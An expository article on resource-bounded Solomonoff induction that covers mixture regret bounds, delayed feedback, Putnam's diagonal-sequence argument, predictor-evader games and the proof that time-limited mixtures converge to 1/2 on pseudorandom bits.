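# Resource-bounded Solomonoff induction and the sequences on which it fails to converge

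## Predicting a sequence with time-limited programs: definitions and scoring

Solomonoff induction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols that came before. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the sequence, gives short programs more weight than long ones, reduces the weight of programs that predicted badly, and forecasts by a weighted vote. With enough data, its predictions come to match any pattern that a computer could have generated. It requires unlimited computing time, so no real machine can run it.

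Resource-bounded versions of Solomonoff induction keep the vote among programs but count only those that answer within a time limit. The limit changes what a good prediction is, because a deterministic sequence generated by a known program can still look like coin flips to any predictor that has to answer quickly. Such a predictor should give each bit probability 1/2. Whether a time-limited learner settles on 1/2, or on the right simple prediction when one is better than 1/2, depends on how the learner works and how soon it sees the correct bits.

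### Solomonoff's mixture

Take a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program written as a string of bits. For a finite string x, Solomonoff's probability M(x) is a sum over programs p whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum counts only minimal programs, those that would no longer produce x if any bits were cut off the end. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution to the sum. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe M(x) more simply as the probability that U's output starts with x when its program is a stream of fair coin flips.

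The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. Suppose only two programs fit a run of twenty 1s: a 10-bit program that prints 1s forever, and an 18-bit program that prints twenty 1s and then 0s. The longer program has 1/256 of the shorter one's weight, so the probability of another 1 is 256/257.

In this version, every program prints definite bits. In a second version, the programs output probabilities, and each has a starting weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for it. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two versions agree up to a constant factor, because a weighted blend of definite sequences can reproduce any computable random source. The second version is more convenient for adding time limits. In it, a *predictor* is a program that outputs a probability for the next bit, a *learner* is an algorithm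 that runs many predictors and compares their success, and a *mixture* is a learner that averages their predictions by weight.

Solomonoff's main theorem concerns a source μ that generates bits at random according to computable probabilities. It bounds the expected sum of squared errors over the whole infinite sequence, where the error at each position is the difference between the mixture's probability of a 1 and the probability under μ. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* gives the bound as −½ ln P, where P is in effect the weight that the mixture gives to μ. For a source with a K-bit description, this is about (K ln 2)/2. (The version in Rathmanner and Hutter is twice as large because they add the squared errors on both symbols.) If a source takes 100 bits to describe, the expected sum is therefore below 35, and the expected number of predictions that miss by 0.1 or more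 is below 3,500. A sum of squares can stay finite only if the squares go to zero, so with probability 1 the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

Some programs print part of a string and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of a next 0 and a next 1 add up to less than 1. For the theorem, Solomonoff rescales them at every step so that they add up to 1.

No program can compute these predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) give a short proof in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Suppose some program could compute them. Then another program could use it to write a sequence bit by bit, always choosing a bit to which M gives probability at most 1/2. The probability M gives to the first t bits would be at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero. But because a program of fixed length prints this sequence, the probability M gives to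 its first t bits can never fall below some fixed positive number, which is a contradiction.

A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length(p)) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The sum increases towards M(x), but nobody can tell at any moment how far below M(x) it is, because a short program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print x. A prediction is a ratio of two such sums, so its approximations can fall as well as rise before they converge.

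### Predictors with a time limit

The weights given to programs can take running time into account. Levin complexity, which Rathmanner and Hutter describe as a computable relative of program length, is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. The speed prior similarly modifies the mixture itself by limiting the time available to programs.

A hard cutoff is cruder and easier to reason about. A predictor receives a position n and the bits revealed so far, and it has a time limit of A(n) steps, for example n³, to output a probability that bit n is 1. If it doesn't finish in time, the learner records its answer as 1/2. This makes every program usable as a predictor, including programs that would never halt, and removes the endless waiting that made M uncomputable.

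The learner needs more time than the predictors because it has to run them. Scott Garrabrant, who worked on this problem with several colleagues in 2015 and 2016, allowed predictors time of order A(n) and the learner time of order A(n)². With A(n) = n³, the learner has about n⁶ steps. Replaying one predictor at all positions up to n takes at most n⁴ steps, so, ignoring simulation overhead, the learner has time to run about n² predictors, or 10,000 at position 100. The list of predictors grows with n and eventually includes any given program. The learner can treat a program that joins late as having answered 1/2 until then, which adds a fixed number of bits of loss and does not matter in the long run.

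In Garrabrant's set-up, the sequence comes from an environment E, a Turing machine that takes n and outputs the bit E(n). The learner receives the code of E as part of its input, so it lacks only the result of a computation that it has no time to finish. It is like someone who must assign a probability to an arithmetical fact before working it out. In Solomonoff's original problem, the program behind the data was unknown and computation time was unlimited.

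Some of these bits will have a pattern that a fast predictor can exploit, and others will not. *Pseudorandom bits* are determined by a computation, but no predictor within the time limit can predict them better than it could predict flips of a coin with a stated bias. The parity of the 2^n-th decimal digit of π is a plausible candidate with bias 1/2 when the limit is n³ steps. Nobody knows how to compute that digit or predict its parity better than chance within that limit, although nobody has proved that it is impossible. Whether bits are pseudorandom depends on the limit, because a predictor with 2^(2n) steps can compute the digit.

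### Log loss and the mixture bound

*Log loss* scores a prediction by minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is infinite if that probability was zero. A predictor that always outputs 1/2 loses exactly 1 bit per prediction, and it serves as the benchmark for bits that no fast program can predict. A predictor that always gives probability 2/3 to a 1 loses 0.585 bits when a 1 occurs and 1.585 bits when a 0 occurs. On a fair coin its loss averages 1.085 bits, which is worse than the benchmark.

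A mixture starts with a positive weight w for each predictor, and the weights add up to 1. After each revealed bit, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor assigned to the bit. The mixture's prediction is the average of the predictors' outputs, weighted by their current weights.

In this example, three predictors always output 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. They start with equal weights, and the bits are 1, 1, 0. The weights below are rescaled to add up to 1.

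| Bits so far | Weight of 1/2 | Weight of 1/3 | Weight of 2/3 | Mixture's probability of a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.537 |
| 1, 1 | 0.310 | 0.138 | 0.552 | 0.569 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.360 | 0.213 | 0.427 | 0.536 |

The two 1s raise the weight of the predictor that outputs 2/3, and the 0 reverses part of that increase. Over the whole sequence, that predictor had a total loss of 2.75 bits, compared with 3 for the constant 1/2 predictor and 3.75 for the one that outputs 1/3. The mixture gave the bits that occurred probabilities of 0.500, 0.537 and 0.431, for a total loss of 3.11 bits.

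It could not have done much worse, and the reason is a short calculation. Let W(n) be the sum of all the weights after n bits, without any rescaling, so that W(0) = 1. The probability that the mixture gives to the next bit that occurs is exactly W(n+1)/W(n). Multiply these ratios together over the first n bits and everything cancels except W(n). So W(n) is the probability that the mixture gave to the whole string. But W(n) is a sum of positive terms, and one of them is w times the probability that a given predictor gave to the string. The sum is at least as large as that one term. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

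mixture's total loss ≤ predictor's total loss + log2(1/w)

for every predictor in the mixture and every n. In the example log2(1/w) is log2(3), or 1.585, so the guarantee was a loss of at most 4.34.

The argument holds whether the bits are random, computed, or chosen by an opponent who has read the learner's code. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the same inequality for the unlimited mixture, where the extra loss on any computable sequence is less than the length in bits of a program for it. The paper also repeats the standard warning that a bad choice of universal machine can make those lengths arbitrarily large, and the guarantee therefore arbitrarily weak.

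As Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the calculation also limits the number of wrong guesses on a sequence that some program prints. Whenever the mixture gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, W falls by at least half. If the mixture contains a program of length L that prints the sequence, with weight 2^(−L), then W never falls below 2^(−L), so W can halve in this way at most L times.

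Solomonoff's theorem follows from the bound and Pinsker's inequality, a standard fact about log loss. Suppose the bits come from a random source μ, which the mixture contains as a predictor with weight w. By Pinsker's inequality, the mixture's expected extra loss at any position, measured in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference between its probability and the true one. The extra losses add up to at most ln(1/w), so the expected squared differences add up to at most ½ ln(1/w). *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2004) states the theorem in this form. It holds for any mixture that includes the true source, even if the other predictors don't range over all programs.

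### Low loss without convergence

Researchers have three goals for these learners, which are easy to confuse. The first is a total loss within a constant of the best predictor's. The second, weaker goal is for average regret per prediction to go to zero, where *regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best predictor it is compared with. The third is for the predictions to converge, so that on pseudorandom bits of bias 1/2 the learner's probabilities approach 1/2 and stay there.

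A learner can have low average regret and still make large errors forever, as long as they are rare. Suppose every bit is 1, and the learner predicts 1 with certainty except at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives 1 a probability of 1/2. After a million bits it has lost 19 bits, an average of about 0.00002 per prediction, but it will keep making the same error at later positions. Leike gives a general form of this example, due to Ryabko and Hutter. For any unbounded function chosen beforehand, the errors can be made so sparse that the total loss grows more slowly than that function. Leike's guarantee for the speed prior also covers only the average error. On any source whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate, the average gap between the speed prior's predictions and the true probabilities goes to zero, but rare large gaps remain possible.

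The choice of score also matters, because a learner scored on wrong guesses instead of log loss can have no regret and still never get the probability right. In another of Leike's examples, a coin lands on 1 a third of the time, and a learner puts that probability at 1/4 forever. Guessing the more likely outcome means guessing 0 every time under either probability, so the learner makes the same mistakes as a predictor that knows the true one. Under log loss, the learner does slightly worse than that predictor on average at every flip.

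A constant bound on total log loss does not guarantee that predictions converge on every individual sequence. Hutter and Muchnik consider Martin-Löf random sequences, which are infinite sequences that pass every effective test of randomness. For fair coin flips, the right prediction on such a sequence is 1/2 at every position. The mixture bound keeps a universal mixture's loss after n bits below n plus a constant, and the definition of randomness keeps it above n minus a constant, so its regret against the constant 1/2 predictor stays between two fixed numbers. They construct a universal mixture and a random sequence on which the predictions still do not converge to 1/2. Regret can stay bounded because lucky gains at some positions offset losses at others. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal mixture has such a sequence.

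Sequences like this don't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because they have probability zero under a fair coin. But a theorem that holds with probability 1 doesn't guarantee convergence on any particular sequence, and a pseudorandom sequence is a particular sequence, computed rather than drawn at random. A proof that a learner converges to 1/2 on pseudorandom bits must therefore use the fact that no fast predictor can beat 1/2 on them to show how the learner itself behaves.

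Convergence can also be slow and uneven where it does occur. Rathmanner and Hutter show that on a sequence of all 1s, Solomonoff's mixture gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) after n ones, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. Round numbers have short programs, so the mixture gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. Leike adds that on a computable sequence, the probability the mixture assigns to anything but the true continuation shrinks more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. A bound on total loss limits the total error but does not give a time by which the errors will have ended.

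### When the answers arrive

The mixture bound assumes *immediate feedback*, meaning that the learner multiplies in the probabilities for bit n before it predicts bit n+1. Nobody remarks on this assumption in ordinary sequence prediction, because the learner is given each bit. But when the bits are results of long computations, the learner has to do those computations to see them.

Suppose that bit n of the sequence takes 2^n steps to compute, and that the learner has n² steps when it predicts bit n. It can finish computing bit k only if 2^k is at most n², so k is at most 2 log2(n). At position 1,000, it can compute about the first 20 bits. At position 1,000,000, it can compute about 40, and it cannot yet check more than 999,900 of its earlier predictions. It can compute bit 100 only at around position 2^50, roughly a million billion predictions after predicting it. This is *delayed feedback*,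 in which the learner makes many predictions before it learns the bits they concern, and the delays grow without limit.

A longer time limit does not necessarily remove the problem. With n⁴ steps the learner would have the first 4 log2(n) bits, which is twice as many but still a vanishing fraction of the first n. The gap on such a sequence is even wider for the learner in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Iterated Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, an early proposal for a time-limited learner. That learner must answer "quickly" about bit n, and it begins by running E for n steps, which is enough for only about log2(n) bits.

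In the proof of the mixture bound, the ratios W(n+1)/W(n) cancel because each prediction uses weights that take account of every earlier bit. When bits arrive with a delay, the ratios no longer cancel. A learner that has only 40 bits at position 1,000,000 uses the weights it had after 40 bits until bit 41 arrives, some 480,000 positions later. If a predictor did well on those 40 bits by luck, its extra weight affects every prediction in between. A single coin flip is enough to make such a learner fail if it has to predict the flip many times before seeing the result.

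Garrabrant sorted the problem into three settings by how soon the environment's bits become available.

In the easiest setting, E computes bit n within A(n+1) steps. Garrabrant assumed that A grows very fast, with A(n+1) much larger than A(n)². A function such as A(n) = 2^(3^n) works, since each value is the cube of the previous one. At position n, the learner can then compute every earlier bit, so feedback is immediate. Computing bit n itself may take far more time than the learner has, so there is still something to predict. Garrabrant thought that an algorithm he called subsequence induction almost completely solved resource-bounded Solomonoff induction in this setting. He also considered the setting the least important of the three, because the assumption is unrealistic.

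In the middle setting, E only has to output every bit eventually, so the number of predictions still awaiting an answer can grow, as in the example with 2^n steps. Garrabrant wrote that it was perhaps surprising how much harder this is, given that the learner eventually sees every bit. One of the properties he most wanted is achievable with immediate feedback but provably impossible in this setting.

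In the hardest setting, E may run forever on some inputs, and only predictions about bits that E outputs count towards the learner's score. Garrabrant was most interested in the example of mathematics. The sentences of a formal theory are numbered, and E searches for a proof or disproof of sentence n, outputting 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a disproof. If the theory can neither prove nor disprove the sentence, E never stops. A good learner for this environment would assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone had proved or refuted them. Garrabrant did not know how much harder this setting was than the middle one, since some algorithms extended to it easily and others did not extend at all. He said he would be very happy with a solution to the middle setting, which he expected to bring most of the benefit.

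## A sequence that always contradicts the predictor

Even with immediate feedback, anyone who has a learner's code can write a program whose output the learner never predicts well. The program runs the learner on the bits so far to compute the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1. The program then outputs 1 if that probability is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The resulting sequence is the learner's *diagonal sequence*. On this sequence, the learner never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the bit that occurs, so its log loss is at least 1 bit per prediction and it never does better than a predictor that always assigns 1/2.

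The mixture from the earlier example has three predictors, which always output 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 and start with equal weights. It first gives a 1 probability 0.5, so the first bit is 0. That raises the weight of the predictor that outputs 1/3, so the probability of a 1 falls to 0.463 and the second bit is 1. The predictors that output 1/3 and 2/3 now have equal weights again, so the probability returns to 0.5 and the third bit is 0. The sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. A very short program could predict it perfectly, but the mixture doesn't contain one. Adding such a program would produce a new mixture with a different diagonal sequence.

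The adversary (the program that writes the sequence) needs little more time than the learner. If it keeps its earlier bits, it runs the learner once per position and flips the predicted bit. If it must compute bit n from scratch, it runs the learner at every position up to n. For a learner that takes n⁶ steps at position n, this adds up to about n⁷/7 steps.

The sequence even fits Garrabrant's easiest setting. With A(n) = 2^(3^n), the learner takes about A(n)² steps at position n, and all its earlier runs together take far fewer. Except perhaps at the first few positions, the adversary finishes bit n within A(n)³ = A(n+1) steps, so the learner can compute that bit before its next prediction. In this setting the learner also receives the adversary's code, which includes a copy of the learner, but the code doesn't help it predict the current bit, because running the code to the end would require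 finishing its own computation and then reversing the result.

### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a proposed formal method for drawing conclusions from evidence. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) reduces the argument to two conditions on a universal predictor. It should converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, and it should itself be computable. No predictor meets both, because a computable predictor has a computable diagonal sequence, on which it never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Leike and Hutter's proof that no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions uses the same idea.

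Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result in terms of prior probabilities. Every computable probability distribution over infinite sequences gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One is the distribution's diagonal sequence, whose first n bits have probability at most 2^(−n).

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers predictors that output a definite 0 or 1. For each one, there is a computable sequence on which every guess is wrong, and the shortest program for that sequence is longer than the predictor's own by at most a constant. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. The paper also shows that roughly n + 2 log2(n) bits are enough. Such a predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. It runs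 all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed enough bits, then predicts the next bit of one that matches the data. The lower limit still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time, because flipping a bit takes little time.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) measures how common these failures are using a game in which two players take turns adding strings of bits to a growing sequence. The first player tries to make the finished sequence one that a given predictor learns, and the second tries to prevent this. The second player can always win by adding, on every turn, bits that contradict the predictor until its share of correct guesses falls below a third. This works against any computable predictor that always answers, even if "learning" only means being right clearly more than half the time in the long run. Belot calls the set of computable sequences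 such a predictor learns "effectively meagre", which means that the second player has a computable winning strategy. The result measures how easily an opponent can produce a sequence the predictor fails to learn, not how often such sequences occur in practice, where most sources of data do not react to the predictor's guesses.

There is also no best predictor. Given a computable predictor and its diagonal sequence, a programmer can build a second predictor that learns the diagonal sequence and everything the first one learns. The second predictor copies the first one's predictions until one is wrong, then uses the program for the diagonal sequence until that makes an error, and keeps switching in this way. Its errors eventually stop on the diagonal sequence and on any sequence the first predictor learns. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

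A predictor that sometimes fails to answer can escape this construction. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a machine, due to Karlis Podnieks, that searches roughly the first log2(n) programs for one that reproduces the n bits seen so far, and then predicts that program's next bit. The machine never uses a program again after it makes a wrong prediction, so each program can cause at most one error, and the share of wrong predictions goes to zero on every computable sequence. But when no program on the list fits the data, the search never ends. An adversary that needs the machine's answer to choose the next bit may then never complete its sequence. A time-limited learner always answers, so it cannot escape this way.

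Belot shows that a computable Bayesian learner can imitate any such machine by placing its probability on the same side of 1/2 as the machine's guess. In his construction the probability differs from 1/2 by at most 0.01, and by less the longer the machine takes to answer. Under log loss, even a correct prediction at 0.51 saves only 0.029 bits compared with always predicting 1/2. Better constructions can't entirely avoid this problem, because if a computable Bayesian learner succeeds on a class of sequences where no machine that always answers can, its probabilities must keep returning close to 1/2 on some of those sequences.

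### Convergence to 1/2

By Putnam's standard, a learner fails on its diagonal sequence because it doesn't predict the actual bits. But a time-limited learner only has to output a probability of 1/2 for bits that none of its predictors can predict, and a mixture's diagonal sequence consists of such bits.

The mixture loses at least n bits on the first n positions. By the mixture bound, it loses at most log2(1/v) bits more than any predictor in it with starting weight v, so that predictor loses at least n − log2(1/v) bits. The constant 1/2 predictor loses exactly n bits, so the other predictor's total advantage over it never exceeds log2(1/v), however long the sequence runs.

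If the mixture contains the constant 1/2 predictor, its own predictions converge to 1/2 on this sequence. The derivation needs only the mixture bound and immediate feedback. Let w be the starting weight of the constant 1/2 predictor, and let p(k) be the probability that the mixture gives to the bit that occurs at position k. Since p(k) is at most 1/2, the mixture loses 1 + e(k) bits there, where

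e(k) = log2(1/(2p(k))) ≥ 0.

The constant 1/2 predictor loses exactly n bits on the first n positions, so the mixture loses at most n + log2(1/w). Subtracting n leaves

e(1) + e(2) + … + e(n) ≤ log2(1/w)

for every n. The terms are never negative and their sum never passes a fixed number, so they must go to zero. Hence p(k) approaches 1/2. The mixture's probability of a 1 is either p(k) or 1 − p(k), so it approaches 1/2 too.

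With w = 1/8, the total excess loss is at most 3 bits. When the mixture gives the true bit a probability of 0.4, it loses log2(1.25), or about 0.322, bits more than the constant predictor, which loses 1 bit. The mixture can therefore give the true bit a probability of 0.4 or less at most 9 times in the infinite sequence, 0.25 or less at most 3 times, and 0.49 or less at most 102 times.

In the three-predictor example, the mixture's probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2 at odd positions. At even positions it starts at 0.463 and rises to 0.479 at position 22 and 0.4997 at position 102. The total excess loss rises towards its upper bound of log2(3), or 1.585 bits.

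The constant 1/2 predictor is essential here. A mixture of only the other two predictors has the same diagonal sequence, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., but its probability of a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 4/9 forever. It loses an extra 0.17 bits at every second position, so its excess loss grows without limit.

The mixture bound alone did not give convergence on the random sequence that Hutter and Muchnik constructed, because the learner's lucky gains offset its losses. On the diagonal sequence the learner never gains, because the adversary always picks a bit to which the learner gives probability at most 1/2. The result is also stronger than Solomonoff's theorem in one respect. For a fair coin, the theorem bounds the expected sum of the *squared* gaps between the learner's probability and 1/2 by ½ ln(1/w). On the diagonal sequence, the same number bounds the sum of the gaps themselves, because a gap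 of g adds at least 2g/ln 2 bits to the learner's loss. With w = 1/8, the gaps sum to at most 1.04.

Because the derivation relies on immediate feedback, it gives no protection against an adversary that exploits delays.

### Predictors and evaders

Putnam's adversary defeats the learner by running slightly longer than it does. If the sequence must instead be computed within a time limit, a predictor with enough extra time can learn to predict it. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* restates a lemma that Legg proved: for any computable increasing function f, some computable predictor eventually predicts without error every sequence whose n-th bit a program can print in fewer than f(n) steps for all but finitely many n.

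After n bits, the predictor searches exhaustively by running every program of length n or less for f(n+1) steps. It keeps an ordered list of the programs whose output matches the data, and predicts the next bit output by the first program on the list. The program that generates the sequence eventually appears on the list and stays there. Only finitely many programs come before it, and each drops off the list at its first wrong bit.

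This doesn't contradict Putnam, because the predictor's own diagonal sequence takes too long to compute to fall under the limit f. At position n, the predictor has to run more than 2^n programs. Hibbard considers the limit f(n) = 2^n. Beyond n = 400, this limit exceeds the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. If Lloyd's estimate is right, a predictor for that limit could learn any sequence that a process in our universe could generate, but no computer in the universe could run it.

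Hibbard turns the problem into a game between two programs, a *predictor* and an *evader*. In each round, both choose a bit based on the other's earlier bits. The predictor wins if the bits match, and otherwise the evader wins. Hibbard proves that for every computable time limit, there is a predictor that eventually wins every round against any evader that runs within the limit. There is also an evader that eventually wins every round against any predictor that runs within it. One proof covers both results, because flipping each bit a winning predictor outputs produces a winning evader.

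The winning program in this proof needs a much larger advantage than Putnam's adversary because it isn't given its opponent's code. It has to search through all the programs that the opponent might be, and their number doubles with each extra bit of length. An adversary that already has the learner's code only has to run that one program.

A player that chooses its bits with a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever its opponent does. This player corresponds to the constant 1/2 predictor. Pseudorandom choices give no such guarantee, because an opponent with enough computing time can reproduce them.

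Hibbard also ran the game with small programs that used lookup tables to learn their opponent's behaviour. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the table space and kept it. More frequent random moves made the game stable, and neither side could take all the space. These experiments are weaker evidence than the proof for the claim that computing power decides the contest, because rewarding each win with more table space by itself favours one side taking everything.

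### Low regret and the choice of universal machine

Putnam's argument also weakens a common defence of Solomonoff induction. The weights in Solomonoff's mixture depend on the choice of universal machine. A program that prints only 0s may be short on one machine but, on another, longer than a program that prints ten 0s followed by 1s, so two versions of the mixture can disagree about the next bit. Defenders reply that the disagreement fades with more data. The probabilities that two versions give to any string differ by at most a constant factor. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, their predictions become the same in the limit.

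Defenders answer the separate complaint that nobody can compute these predictions by saying that computers can approximate them. Neth argues that the two replies do not work together, because the approximations need not converge to one another. Let p and q be two computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, p gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, but q may give that sequence a positive probability. If it does, the theorem about fading disagreement no longer applies, because p and q disagree about what is possible. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that one of the two distributions must then assign positive probability to the event that shared evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement.

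Neth's simplest example uses the distribution of a fair coin, which corresponds to the constant 1/2 predictor. Its diagonal sequence is all 0s, because the construction outputs a 0 whenever the predicted probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2. A second distribution might give that sequence probability 1. After any number of 0s, the coin distribution still gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it a probability of 1. The example proves that computable distributions can disagree forever, though neither of these is a serious attempt to approximate Solomonoff's mixture.

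Defenders could accept only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. Neth replies that all of them would then rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, whereas Solomonoff's prior was appealing because it ruled out none. Defenders could also treat the approximations as tools for reporting the predictions of an uncomputable prior, which remains the reasoner's real prior. Neth doubts that a person or machine can have such a prior, since any physical reasoner can apparently represent and act on only a computable one.

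Sterkenburg separates two kinds of success. A predictor is universally *reliable* if its predictions converge to the true probabilities for every computable source. It is universally *optimal* if, on every sequence, its loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. Putnam's argument rules out both for a computable predictor, because the predictor's regret against the program that prints its diagonal sequence grows without limit. But the mixture bound still holds, so a computable mixture is optimal within its own list of predictors, even on the diagonal sequence.

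The calculation behind that bound also resolves part of the worry about universal machines. Suppose two learners mix the same time-limited predictors, and a change of machine alters program lengths by at most 20 bits. Each learner's starting weights are then at least 2^(−20) times the other's, so their total losses never differ by more than 20 bits on any sequence. The learners also agree on which events have probability zero, so the theorem about fading disagreement applies to them. They do rule out some computable sequences, as Neth says they must, but time-limited learners are not meant to predict every computable sequence. In practice, though, translating a program from one machine to another can slow it down, so a predictor that just meets the time limit on one machine may exceed it on the other. The two learners would then no longer mix the same predictors.

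Low regret is also a weaker guarantee than agreement between predictions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of Solomonoff's own predictor, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other, even though their losses differ by at most a constant.

Sterkenburg also examines whether a looser notion of computability could make universal prediction possible. Programs can approximate Solomonoff's M from below, and M is universal among all the functions of its kind that they can approximate in this way. This seems to escape Putnam's argument, but no program can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, an adversary could print 1s until the approximation showed that M gave another 1 a probability above 1/2, then print a single 0 and start again. M learns every computable sequence, including any that ends in 1s forever, so the adversary would always get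 another chance to print a 0. The result would be a computable sequence on which M kept making errors, which is a contradiction. For still looser notions of computability, a version of Putnam's original argument shows that universal prediction fails.

Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and he is sceptical of treating Solomonoff induction as a standard for practical methods. Every computable approximation loses universal reliability, the one property that set Solomonoff induction apart. Any computable method also counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction rules out no computable method. Sterkenburg recommends examining the assumptions built into a learner instead. For a time-limited mixture, those assumptions are in its list of predictors and their starting weights.

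## Unpredictable bits revealed one by one

A mixture can gain on the constant 1/2 predictor on pseudorandom bits, though never on its own diagonal sequence. If it assigns probability 0.6 to a 1, it loses 0.263 bits less than the constant predictor when a 1 occurs and 0.322 bits more when a 0 occurs. On a fair coin, this prediction loses 0.029 bits more on average, but lucky outcomes can offset that loss. A proof of convergence on pseudorandom bits has to rule out lucky gains that continue forever, as they do in Hutter and Muchnik's example.

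The proof defines "pseudorandom" in terms of a predictor's *gain*, which is n minus its total loss after n bits. This is how far the predictor is ahead of the constant 1/2 predictor. A sequence is pseudorandom with bias 1/2, for some time limit, if each predictor within that limit has a gain that never exceeds some constant, which may differ between predictors. Fair coin flips meet this condition with probability 1, because the chance that a given predictor's gain ever reaches k bits is at most 2^(−k).

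Computable sequences of this kind provably exist. One is the diagonal sequence of a slow mixture that contains every predictor within the limit. The mixture bound limits how much each of these predictors can gain on that sequence. For a coin with a different bias, the adversary picks at each position a bit to which the slow mixture gives no more probability than the coin does. Such a bit always exists because the mixture's two probabilities add up to 1, as do the coin's. These sequences are artificial, but the proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about the digits of π.

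### The midpoint argument

Let M be a mixture that contains the constant 1/2 predictor with starting weight w. Suppose that M's probability of a 1 differs from 1/2 by at least 0.1 at infinitely many positions. A second predictor, the *midpoint*, runs M and outputs the average of M's probability and 1/2. When M outputs 0.6, the midpoint outputs 0.55. The gains of M and the midpoint at that position, in bits, are as follows.

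| Bit that occurs | M's gain | Half of M's gain | Midpoint's gain | Midpoint's gain minus half of M's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.132 | 0.138 | 0.006 |
| 0 | −0.322 | −0.161 | −0.152 | 0.009 |

The midpoint wins a little more than half of what M wins, and it loses a little less than half of what M loses. This holds at every position where M strays from 1/2, because the ordinary average of two different positive numbers is larger than their geometric mean. If M gives the bit that occurs probability 1/2 + g, the midpoint's gain exceeds half of M's by

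½ log2(1 + g²/(1 + 2g)),

which is zero when g is zero and positive otherwise. A stray of 0.1 or more in either direction therefore earns the midpoint at least 0.00599 bits over half of M's gain.

By the mixture bound, M's total gain never falls below −log2(1/w). After s strays of at least 0.1, the midpoint's total gain is therefore at least

0.00599 s − ½ log2(1/w).

If the strays never end, the midpoint's lead grows without limit, and the sequence is not pseudorandom for predictors as slow as the midpoint. On a sequence that is pseudorandom for them, M therefore strays by 0.1 only finitely often. The same calculation works for any fixed distance, so M converges to 1/2. With w = 1/8, for example, 2,000 strays would put the midpoint more than 10 bits ahead, and the chance of that on fair coin flips is below 1 in 1,000. Small strays take much longer to detect, because a stray of 0.01 may add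 only 0.00007 bits to the midpoint's lead.

Since the midpoint has to run M, the bits must be pseudorandom for predictors that take slightly longer than M. If they are pseudorandom only for the predictors inside M, the last step fails, because the midpoint isn't one of those. The bits can meet the stronger condition even with immediate feedback. In Garrabrant's easiest setting with A(n) = 2^(3^n), a mixture that runs n predictors for A(n) steps each takes about n·A(n) steps, while the environment has A(n)³ steps to compute the bit. This is ample time to produce bits that a predictor as slow as M can't predict.

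The time condition also explains how Hutter and Muchnik's example is possible. Martin-Löf randomness limits the gain of every predictor whose probabilities for whole strings a program can approximate from below, including their mixture. The midpoint between the mixture's prediction and 1/2 depends on ratios of those probabilities, which programs cannot in general approximate from below. Martin-Löf randomness therefore does not limit the midpoint's gain, which grows forever on their sequence.

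The result is weaker if pseudorandomness requires only that no predictor gains a fixed amount per bit on average. The midpoint's total gain could still grow without limit, as long as it grew slowly enough. The argument then shows that the frequency with which M strays goes to zero, but M might never stop straying.

The argument follows in a few steps from the mixture bound, and similar arguments appear in the literature on betting. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) considers two forecasters and two gamblers, each of whom bets against one of the forecasters at that forecaster's odds. If the forecasts differ by enough over time, the gamblers have a joint strategy that makes at least one of them infinitely rich. The strategy in *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) is to bet according to the geometric mean of the two forecasts, rescaled so that its probabilities add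 up to 1. Here the two forecasters are M and the constant 1/2 predictor. If M forecasts 0.6, the rescaled mean is about 0.5505, and betting according to it at even odds gains 0.0073 bits more than half of what betting according to M would gain, whichever bit occurs. Unlimited winnings against either forecaster lead to the same contradiction, because M's loss never exceeds the constant predictor's by more than a fixed amount.

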